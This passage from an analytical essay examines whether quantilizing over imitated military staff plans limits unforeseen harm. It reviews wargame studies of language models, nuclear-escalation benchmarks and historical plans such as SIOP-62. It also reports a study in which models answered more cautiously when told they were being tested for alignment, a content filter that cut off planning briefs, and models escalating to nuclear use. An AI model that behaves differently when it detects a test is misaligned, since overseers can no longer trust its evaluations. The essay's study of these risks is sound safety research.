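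The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether score-seeking is simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

### What carries over to quantilizing

A quantilizer with a moderate q handles this problem much better than a KL limit does because of its probability cap. In the table, the strange plan ranks first on the stated objective and has the smallest share consistent with the argument.

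| Extra description, Δ | Imitator's chance of the plan | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.001-quantilizer | KL budget that allows it every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3% | 31% | 100% | 3.5 nats |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 1% | 98% | 6.9 nats |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13.9 nats |

The argument fully applies when q is small enough that the top slice contains only the strange plan. At any q, the cap is relative to the imitator rather than to real officers.

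As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, taken from earlier work by Cohen. It keeps the hypotheses that still have substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give a night attack 50, 45 and 40 percent, the imitator gives it 40 percent. If they give an attack on the waterworks 6, 0 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it zero. These minimums usually add up to less than 100 percent, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

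This imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action, as long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps. Designers can make the true description's inclusion as close to certain as they like by keeping more hypotheses, but the imitator will then request help more often.

Cohen and colleagues use this property to repair KL limits, but it would also repair the quantilizer's guarantee. If ν(a) is the cautious imitator's probability for plan a and p(a) is the real staff's, then

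Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ p(a)/q

So the cap is relative to the staff again. If the imitator's probabilities add up to only 50 percent, a 0.1-quantilizer still has the 10 percent it needs. If they add up to 4 percent, it can choose a plan only 40 percent of the time and has to ask the officers for one the rest of the time.

Requests for help become rare in the long run, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But they will come mostly in new situations, when officers are likely to be busiest. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, which is a larger problem. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover every relevant possibility.

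### Models and experts in the same crisis

Wargames offer some evidence of how closely today's models resemble military and political staffs. The models in these games are general-purpose assistants trained to be helpful and harmless, so the results apply best to an army that simply prompts a commercial model to plan like a staff. A model trained only to predict staff documents might resemble a staff more closely.

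Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same wargame to language models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They had 21 possible actions across both moves. Three OpenAI models each simulated teams of six players, with 80 games for each version of the instructions.

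How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate for 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and the newer GPT-4o for only 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Human teams that de-escalated in the first move chose aggressive actions in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and about 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

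The lack of variety is a more serious problem for a quantilizer, because it works by selecting among the different plans that real staffs produce when their officers differ. The researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others, but neither description significantly changed what the models chose. The simulated players also made short statements and rarely disagreed.

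Even a model that matched the experts on all 21 actions might combine them in ways no expert would. Twenty-one yes-or-no choices allow about two million combinations, and 48 teams can choose at most 48 of them. If no team chose a certain action, its true rate among experts could still be nearly 6 percent.

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023 that was developed from the same Stanford scenario but had the opposite result. A human team and GPT-4 each played the US National Security Council's deputies committee, and staff members played China against each separately. The humans threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 was more defensive and emphasized high-level diplomacy. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and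 Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

This was a single game, and the people playing China were Americans who had heard some of the human team's discussions. Still, it shows that a model can differ from a staff by being too cautious, which may also do harm. GPT-4 also ignored parts of some prompts. It proposed evacuation and humanitarian plans that the human team hadn't thought of, and the team said afterward that it would often have adopted such ideas. These proposals are useful in a planning aid, but in a base distribution they are another, probably harmless, departure from what staffs write.

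### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 percent.

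| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened because random accidents in the simulation escalated the actions it had chosen, while Gemini chose its one strategic war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

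GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A designer who tested the model only on problems without deadlines would have badly misjudged the plans it makes when there is one.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced lower rates. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats, and no model chose use more than 1.9 percent of the time.

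The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models and from the pressure of playing against an opponent that also escalates.

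Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A base distribution needs some spread, but the spread has to resemble the variation among officers, and here some of it may come from the order of the options.

The choice of language can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An army would not want its base distribution to depend on which language the model reasons in.

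### Are these results about people at all?

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames played by language models produce data about the models, not about the people who make decisions in wars. This is a good reason not to use Payne's games to predict how a real crisis would go. The objection matters less here, because a quantilizer's designer wants to know about the models.

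The objection still exposes a gap in the evidence. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't measure how differently a human staff would have acted. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which suggests the models are much more willing to use them than people are. But Payne points out that the record is short, and that people might behave differently under enough pressure.

Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and voice their doubts only in private. If this is right, a model trained on public text will imitate what strategists publish, which may differ greatly from what staffs write for their own commanders.

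### Models trained on military documents

An army could reduce this difference by training a model on its own documents. Publicly described models of this kind are trained mainly on manuals and reference material. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) introduced a set of tests of Army knowledge and TRACLM, a series of models trained on unclassified US Army doctrine.

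In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a small commercial model that can run on a laptop without a network connection. They trained it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On four sets of military questions, covering infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general knowledge, it roughly matched or beat GPT-5 in most comparisons.

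These are useful results for a reference tool, but they are weak evidence of planning ability. Someone can know the manual's guidance on river crossings without choosing among the options as a staff would. In addition, the training records for EdgeRunner 20B were questions and answers that other language models had written from the documents. Such records teach a model the content of doctrine but give it few examples of how officers plan.

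*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to staff work. It covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before it writes courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 specific things that a good brief should or shouldn't contain. Twenty models then wrote briefs, and another model graded them.

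The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer. The models were especially weak at working out what the commander would need to know before making later decisions. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

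Omissions are a likely source of the unmodeled harm that quantilizing is meant to limit. A planner who leaves the hospital out of the analysis has no reason to route trucks around it. If models omit such things more often than officers do, the models' plans will cause more unmodeled harm on average, and the quantilizer's limit on that harm will rise in proportion.

We can't tell from MA-Bench whether language models plan like human staffs, because it includes no briefs written by human staffs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Officers might also miss many of the 1,257 items. A model could score higher than a staff and still imitate it poorly, since a base distribution should have the staff's ordinary weaknesses as well as its strengths.

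A commercial model's safety training could distort the base. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief for one of the ten crises and four of the five for another, so a quantilizer would have almost no plans to choose from in those two crises.

### What a good test would look like

A fair test would use planning problems that the model hasn't seen. Many staffs would write plans for each problem, and the model would write plans from the same documents. Experienced officers, without knowing which set the model wrote, would then compare how often each technique appears, which techniques appear together, and how much the plans vary.

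Asking officers to guess which plans came from the model is too weak a test on its own. Suppose the model matches staffs perfectly except for 1 percent of its plans, which no staff would write. Even a perfect judge who saw one plan at a time would guess correctly only 50.5 percent of the time, and distinguishing that accuracy from chance would take tens of thousands of plans. Searching the model's plans for ones that no staff would write is much more efficient, since about 300 plans would very probably include at least one.

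The test should also include situations that are new to the model. Designers could train it only on documents from before a major change, such as the arrival of cheap attack drones, and then compare its plans with the plans that staffs wrote afterward. A model that failed would be unfit, though passing wouldn't prove that a model can handle the next surprise.

The model shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but when it was added, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. An army should therefore test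 a model with exactly the prompts it will use in planning.

### Checking the rare plans

Rare plans are the hardest to check and matter most when quantilizing. It takes about 3,000 of the model's plans, with none that a human staff would never write, to show that a 0.1-quantilizer has less than a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan. The same number is needed to test for disasters in a live staff's plans. A model can easily write that many, but at 20 minutes per plan, officers would need 1,000 hours to read them.

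Officers could read fewer plans by checking only those the quantilizer might choose. The designer would draw a large sample, rank it on the stated objective and give officers a random selection from the top tenth. Reading about 300 of these without finding a bad one would be enough, because the quantilizer picks from the same group. Officers would also see whether strange plans are concentrated at the top, as Cohen and colleagues' argument suggests they might be.

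The officers only have to judge whether a staff would plausibly have written the plan. They don't have to recognize every hidden harm, which would be impossible, because the quantilizer's guarantee limits the harms that staff plans already contain. The officers may still disagree, since four trained planners who graded the same items in MA-Bench agreed only moderately, so each plan would need several readers. Plans that look normal but contain subtle errors would also get through.

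For much rarer plans, designers could borrow methods from AI safety testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then samples from the altered model. The more the alteration raised a bad output's probability, the less weight that output gets in the estimate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no bad outputs.

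In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each of many prompts is to produce a certain bad behavior. They find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as they test more prompts, which lets them forecast behavior across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. An army that had tried 1,000 planning problems might forecast the worst case among a million, though nobody seems to have tried this with war plans.

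Such estimates apply only to the model and the problems that produced them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the frequency varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts. An army would have to repeat its tests after every update to the model and run new ones after the enemy did something unprecedented. Officers would have to write the plans themselves until the new tests were finished.

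## Are human war plans safe enough to start from?

Even if a quantilizer imitates a military staff perfectly, its safety depends on the staff's plans, because quantilizing only limits the expected unforeseen harm to a multiple of the harm those plans would cause. If they would cause an average of 100,000 unforeseen deaths, the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is an average of one million.

Military staffs have written some terrible plans that governments then approved. The three below are among the most notorious of the past 120 years, so they show how bad an approved plan can be but not how bad most are. Some of the costs surprised the planners, but people had foreseen many others and either accepted them or left them out of the plan. A quantilizer inherits both kinds of cost because it starts from human plans, which include whatever officers habitually accept or overlook.

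### Germany's plan for the west, 1905–1914

Before the First World War, the German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. In *The Schlieffen Plan* (Schlieffen, 1905), the staff's outgoing chief proposed going around the French border fortresses by marching through three neutral countries, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) gives the intended timetable, in which the army would destroy the French southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing. It would then turn east against Russia, but nobody ever worked out that half of the plan.

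Schlieffen foresaw several costs and accepted them. He expected Belgium to resist and set aside five reserve corps to surround its army in Antwerp. He planned for the invaders to live off Belgium and northern France, and expected the people there to find more food elsewhere if put under "appropriate pressure". He also predicted that the army would be too weak to get around Paris, and called for at least eight new army corps.

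His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the basic plan but came to expect a long war. He left the Netherlands out of the invasion so that a blockaded Germany could still trade through it. He tried to build long-term stockpiles, but the War Ministry blocked him. In a letter of July 29, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) warned the chancellor of a war that would destroy almost all of European civilization for decades. He also argued that Germany would have to mobilize if Austria and Russia clashed, and that its military position was getting worse by the day.

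The staff misjudged some things, including how hard the Belgians would fight and how soon the Russians would enter East Prussia. But the largest cost was years of trench warfare and attrition, which German military leaders had long imagined as the worst outcome. Stein finds that the Germans planned the opening moves carefully but did almost no planning for the war as a whole. The army and navy had no joint plan, and economic planning had glaring gaps.

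The plan was typical of the staff that wrote it. German officers disagreed about how long a war would last but agreed that they needed a powerful offensive. Officers in other European armies also believed in the offensive. In 1913 Moltke dropped the alternative plan for attacking Russia first. The historian Terence Zuber has argued that Schlieffen's planning was flexible and basically defensive, though many other historians reject this.

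A quantilizer drawing on this staff's plans would therefore have chosen an attack on France almost every time, whatever the value of q. The probability cap protects against mistakes that are rare in the base distribution, but most of this staff's plans made this one. If a plan already makes up 90 percent of the distribution, a quantilizer can't make it much more likely, but it can't be relied on to avoid it either.

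### The first integrated nuclear plan, SIOP-62

In 1960 the United States combined the nuclear attack plans of several commands into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they could hit by aiming at 1,060 points. Under the plan, the United States would send 3,267 weapons if it had at least 14 hours to prepare.

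The planners knew roughly how many people this would kill. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports the Joint Chiefs' own estimates from June 1961: 108 million dead in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and about 2.6 million in Poland. The Soviet figure may be too low, since the same document also gives it as 54 percent of 217 million, which would be 117 million. The Joint Chiefs also estimated that striking first would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, so they expected heavy retaliation.

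The briefing advised against sparing the cities. Fallout from strikes on military targets would still kill many millions, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that attacking only those targets had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

Some of the destruction came from the planners' measure of success. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75 percent assurance of delivering a weapon to each target, but the plan called for 95 percent assurance of destroying targets that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon had a 60 percent chance of success, two would be enough for 75 percent assurance, but 95 percent would take four. The two extra weapons would increase the assurance slightly and produce much more fallout, which the planners' measure did not count.

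*U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (National Security Archive, 2004) reports that U.S. plans would have hit a Russian city the size of Nagasaki with three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined twelve times the explosive power that destroyed Nagasaki. Senior commanders complained about the danger to their own side. Human planners can evidently over-optimize a flawed measure even without AI.

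Everyone's calculations left out at least one possible harm: nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests. Scientists did not publish the first estimates of it until the early 1980s, so no reviewer could have raised it as an objection to the plan in 1961.

SIOP-62 was typical of the staff that wrote it, since that staff's job was to produce a single plan. Its 14 options differed mainly in how much of the force had time to get ready, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the plan as "designed for execution as a whole". It was less typical of American officials generally, since the National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower, his science adviser and Navy leaders all criticized its overkill. A base distribution that included plans by Navy officers might have contained smaller attacks, but this is a guess, because they were never asked to write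 those plans.

### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had a plan from the 1990s for invading Iraq with more than 380,000 troops. In *TOP SECRET POLO STEP* (Battle and Blanton, 2007), the National Security Archive published slides from the command's later planning. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed for a smaller force, and a very small group of planners drafted several lighter versions during 2002. One version could have begun with a Marine expeditionary unit and two Army brigades.

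The slides from August 2002 assumed that a credible provisional government would be in place by the day of the invasion and that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons. The slides also projected that 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006, when the actual number was well over 100,000.

The planners' own command had foreseen much of what went wrong. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) describes Desert Crossing, a set of war games the command ran in 1999. The report on the games warned that Iraq might split along religious or ethnic lines and that factions might try to wipe out their enemies. General Anthony Zinni, who had run the games, said that he called the command before the invasion to recommend the report and that nobody there had heard of it.

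RAND's *After Saddam* finds that many US agencies identified postwar problems in 2002 and early 2003, but few of their ideas entered the serious planning. Senior policymakers were optimistic about postwar conditions, and senior commanders assumed that civilians would deal with them. After Saddam Hussein fell, looters damaged infrastructure that had survived the combat, and an insurgency developed.

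The financial forecasts had similar gaps. In September 2002 the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that each month of war would cost $6 billion to $9 billion and each month of occupation $1 billion to $4 billion, plus the cost of moving troops there and back (Crippen, 2002). By those estimates, a month of war and six months of occupation would have cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. Crippen declined to guess how long either would last, and left out casualties and reconstruction. By February 2003 the Pentagon was privately estimating up to $85 billion for the war and six months of occupation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq War Cost Could Soar, Pentagon Says*.

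The outside economist William Nordhaus did better by allowing for a bad outcome. In *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq* (2002), he estimated that the war would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over the following decade. The CBO later put direct spending at $500 billion, and Joseph Stiglitz and a colleague estimated a total of about $3 trillion, including veterans' care, interest and damage to the economy.

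The light invasion force was not typical of the command's planning, so quantilizing would have offered some protection against it. If the command's officers, left to themselves, would have proposed so small a force in one of every 50 plans, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked plans by how soon the war could start would have chosen such a plan at most 20 percent of the time. A maximizer might have chosen one every time. Quantilizing would have offered very little protection against the missing occupation plan, because the command normally neglected the occupation. Zinni had found the same gap in the older, larger plan, and RAND reports that postwar operations were always a low priority at the command.

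### What staffs refuse to do

A fair assessment of human planning has to include the bad ideas that staffs and governments reject, which are much less famous than the ones they carry out. In 1913 the German admiralty staff war-gamed an attack on the Royal Navy in British waters. The German fleet was destroyed in the game, and the navy did not adopt the plan. In December 2002 Lieutenant General David McKiernan argued for a larger invasion of Iraq than the version then in favor, and Rumsfeld accepted his plan by the end of the month.

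Political leaders reject plans too. Stein recounts that chiefs of the German General Staff called for preventive wars in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and that the government refused each time. Schlieffen probably lost his post over the 1905 call. A quantilizer benefits from such refusals only if its base distribution consists of plans that political leaders did not reject, or if those leaders can still reject the plan it picks.

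SIOP-62 killed nobody, because no president ordered it. That restraint would be gone if an AI system drew plans from an archive containing SIOP-62 and a commander carried them out. Someone who judged archived plans by the harm they had caused would miss this danger and count SIOP-62 as perfectly safe.

Other restraints are harder to see because they concern plans that officers never propose. No staff officer suggests poisoning the town's wells to speed up the river crossing, and nobody needs to write a rule against it. A quantilizer therefore never chooses such a plan, while a maximizer would need explicit penalties for poisoning wells and for every other atrocity that officers take for granted they won't commit.

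Even SIOP-62 contained some restraint. Its planners had to limit the danger to allies and to people in the Soviet Union's satellite states, whom they did not hold responsible for their governments. But they still wrote a plan that would have killed more than 200 million people. Tacit restraint reflects what a particular institution considers normal, which can change a lot under secrecy, fear and routine.

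Human plans are a much safer starting point than an unrestricted search, but they still carry a small chance of enormous harm. Whether the quantilizer's guarantee is useful depends on how likely and how severe that harm is.

### Why rare wars dominate the average

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the frequency of wars falls as a power of their severity. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that this means one mathematical function describes both common small wars and rare catastrophic ones. Aaron Clauset tested this with modern methods in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated that the probability density falls as x^−1.53, where x is the number of deaths. His follow-up, *On the frequency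 and severity of interstate wars* (2019), concludes that Richardson was largely right.

With that exponent, the chance that a war kills more than a given number of people falls by about 70 percent each time that number rises tenfold. Each tenfold band of deaths therefore contains about 30 percent as many wars as the band below it, but each of those wars kills about ten times as many people, so the band adds about three times as much to the average. If the bands went on forever, the average would be infinite, as it would for any exponent of 2 or less.

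Real wars can't kill more people than there are, so the average is finite, but it depends heavily on where the distribution stops and on the exact exponent:

| Exponent | Largest possible war | Median deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 8 billion | 26,000 | 5.6 million |
| 1.53 | 100 million | 26,000 | 0.7 million |
| 1.46 | 8 billion | 32,000 | 11.2 million |
| 1.60 | 8 billion | 22,000 | 2.8 million |

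In the top row, the average is more than 200 times the median. The worst 1 percent of wars, those with more than about 37 million deaths, account for 92 percent of that average. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has observed a war anywhere near the upper limit.

If the average cost were infinite, the quantilizer's guarantee on expected cost would be meaningless, because 1/q times infinity is still infinity. If the average is finite but depends on a few very large wars, the guarantee is loose. For a government quantilizing over decisions whose costs followed the top row, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost could be as high as 56 million deaths. The reward errors discussed earlier had heavy tails in the objective, but this heavy tail is in the harm itself, so scoring everything else more accurately would not remove it.

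The probability cap still helps even when the average death toll is infinite. If 1 percent of the staff's decisions lead to more than 37 million deaths, at most 10 percent of a 0.1-quantilizer's decisions can.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar view of war using a different method in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They examined conflicts over roughly two thousand years, mainly those with more than 50,000 deaths, and allowed for errors in the historical figures. They assumed that a conflict's death toll has an upper limit but behaves like a power law below it. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats their conclusions that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling and that simple year-on-year averages underestimate it.

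Researchers disagree about whether war has changed since 1945. Clauset found that the relative peace since then would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård replied in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) with a method that tests for a change across wars of all sizes, not only the largest. They found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely around 1950. If they are right, a base distribution of recent plans is safer than the whole historical record implies. But a change in the typical war would be weak evidence about the very largest wars, which account for most of the average death toll.

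These data describe whole wars, but a quantilizer chooses individual plans. A war's death toll depends on thousands of plans on both sides, as well as on weather, politics and luck. The figures also exclude wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths, and they count all battle deaths, including those that a planner's objective might already penalize. Most plans, such as one for a river crossing, could not cause 37 million deaths, but a few could by starting or widening a war, as the 1914 plan shows.

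Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found that deaths in individual violent events also follow power laws in conflicts around the world from 1989 to 2016. A single event is closer in scale to the result of one tactical plan than a whole war is, so it would be reasonable to infer that the costs of tactical plans have heavy tails too, but nobody seems to have measured this.

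### Setting q from a limit on risk

*Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on LessWrong, suggests adjusting the fraction kept according to one's tolerance for risk. The guarantee turns that advice into a formula. Let B be the average unmodeled cost of the staff's plans and C the highest expected unmodeled cost that the state will accept. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most B/q, so the state can be sure of staying within its limit if B/q ≤ C, which means

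q ≥ B/C

Suppose a planner scores river crossings only by speed, and the state will accept an expected 100 civilian deaths. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve example.

| Average deaths under staff plans, B | Smallest allowable q | Hours gained over the average staff plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 150 | None | None |

In the last row, even copying the staff's plans would exceed the limit, so no choice of q could help. The state would need better plans, a different operation or a higher tolerance for civilian deaths.

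The rule limits an average, but a government may care more about the chance of a disaster, which the rule can limit in the same way. If staffs write a disastrous plan once in 1,000 attempts and the state will accept a 1 in 200 chance of one, q must be at least 0.2. This version requires an estimate of how often disasters happen but not of how large they are, so it suits heavy-tailed costs better.

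B is very hard to estimate, partly because it includes costs that nobody has thought of yet, just as nobody had thought of nuclear winter in 1961. Even after an army carries out a plan, it can be impossible to separate the plan's effects from the effects of other causes. Historians still argue about how much of the First World War to blame on Germany's plan, and different answers would change B by millions of deaths.

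When costs have heavy tails, the average over past wars tends to be too low. In the top row of the table of war deaths, an army with data on 50 wars would have a 61 percent chance of having seen none of the worst 1 percent of wars. The average in its records would then be about 450,000 deaths per war, less than a tenth of the true 5.6 million, and a q based on that average would be more than ten times too small.

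People also disagree about which costs to count. Stiglitz's $3 trillion estimate for the Iraq war is six times the CBO's $500 billion, and neither includes a value for Iraqi lives. People are having the same argument about the 2026 war in Iran. *'I am certain'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a Harvard policy expert put the cost at $2 billion a day and expected the total to exceed $1 trillion. At that daily rate, the fighting would have to last 500 days to cost $1 trillion, so most of the total presumably comes afterward.

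Nordhaus's range for Iraq shows how much this uncertainty affects q. Suppose a planner had scored invasion plans only by how quickly they reached Baghdad, leaving the entire financial cost unmodeled, and the government was willing to risk $4 trillion. Then q could have been as low as 0.025 if B was $100 billion, but would have had to be at least 0.475 if B was $1.9 trillion, which means choosing from nearly half of the staff's plans.

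A state that is unsure of B should use the probability-weighted average of B's possible values, including the unlikely ones. In the river-crossing example, if planners think 5 and 50 deaths are equally likely values for B, they should use 27.5, and q must be at least 0.275. But if they also see a 1 percent chance that the crossing will set off a wider war, making B 10,000, that possibility alone adds 100 deaths to the average, which uses up the whole allowance even if the quantilizer does no optimizing.

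## Does the guarantee hold over a long campaign against an enemy who reacts?

The 1/q cap applies to a single choice, but a campaign involves many. Commanders decide where to cross the river, when to rest the troops, and how to respond to an unexpected counterattack. A quantilizer could choose again at each of these points, or choose one plan for the whole campaign at the start. Choosing one plan at the start is much safer, but much harder to carry out.

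### How the caps multiply

The caps multiply across successive decisions, as they do when a system quantilizes a plan's annexes separately. If a quantilizer makes every decision, a particular sequence of n decisions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as if the staff had made them. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, that limit is ten billion times. A quantilizer that chooses once among whole campaign plans, also with q = 0.1, can make the same sequence at most ten times as likely.

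| Decisions | Cap on a sequence when q = 0.1 each time | q needed each time to keep the total cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 0.93 |

With q at 0.79, the system discards only the worst fifth of the options at each decision.

A system can reach these enormous multiples through orders that all look normal. Suppose a division makes ten decisions in a month-long campaign, and at each one its staff would postpone truck maintenance 10 percent of the time to gain a few hours. One postponement does little harm, but ten in a row leave the division without working trucks. If the staff made each decision independently, it would postpone all ten times in one campaign out of ten billion. If postponing always scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that makes each decision separately will postpone all ten times in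 every campaign, while one that chooses a whole plan at once will do so in at most one campaign out of a billion.

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a player makes the same kind of choice again and again. An officer reviewing the division's orders one at a time would miss the problem, because staffs issue each of those orders fairly often.

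Real officers would remember the earlier postponements and become less willing to postpone again. An imitation model given the campaign's history should likewise assign a lower probability to another postponement. If staffs would postpone a fourth time in only 1 percent of cases, the quantilizer can do so in at most 10 percent. This helps only with harms that officers notice building up.

Separate choices are also safe if the total hidden cost is just the sum of each decision's hidden costs. Suppose each postponement adds two hours of repairs, however many others there have been. The staff's ten decisions then add an average of two hours and the quantilizer's add 20, which is within the usual limit of ten times the staff's average. But this requires that no combination of decisions causes extra harm, and that earlier decisions don't put the army in situations where later ones do more harm.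 Designers can't check either condition for costs they haven't thought of.

For the same total cap, choosing a whole plan at once also gives better results. Suppose a plan consists of ten independent decisions, and the hours saved by whole staff plans follow the earlier bell curve. Choosing from the best tenth of whole plans saves 17.5 hours on average, compared with 11.3 hours for ten separate choices with q at 0.79. The whole-plan quantilizer does better because it can accept an ordinary decision in one place if the others are very good, instead of being equally selective about every decision.

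### One plan for the whole campaign

A plan for a whole campaign has to include branches, which are instructions for what to do if, say, a bridge is down or the enemy attacks from the south. If any of three situations can arise on each of ten days, a complete plan needs 29,524 separate decisions, and no staff writes plans like that.

An imitation model could supply the branches without writing them out. Its output depends on the text it reads and a series of random numbers. If the designer fixes those numbers in advance for every possible history, the model will give one definite answer to any report, so the model and its numbers together form a complete plan. The system could draw 1,000 sets of random numbers, run each through many simulated campaigns, and pick one at random from the 100 sets with the best average scores. During the real campaign, officers would give the model reports and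 follow its answers.

This would keep the cap at ten for the entire campaign. No sequence of orders and events could become more than ten times as likely as it would be if the same model ran the campaign without selection. An inaccurate simulator would make the scores less useful but would not weaken the cap. If the enemy did something that never came up in the simulations, the model's response would be an ordinary draw from its imitation of the staff, because the ranking would not have selected for that response.

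Testing 1,000 plans in 100 simulated campaigns each would be expensive, since it means simulating 100,000 campaigns. The officers would also have to keep following the chosen plan even when a new search turned up one that looked better.

### When events force a new plan

The staff would sometimes have good reason to abandon its plan, since an ally might leave the war or the political aim might change. If the staff quantilizes again after each of three such surprises, it makes four choices in all, and with q = 0.1 each time the total cap is 10,000.

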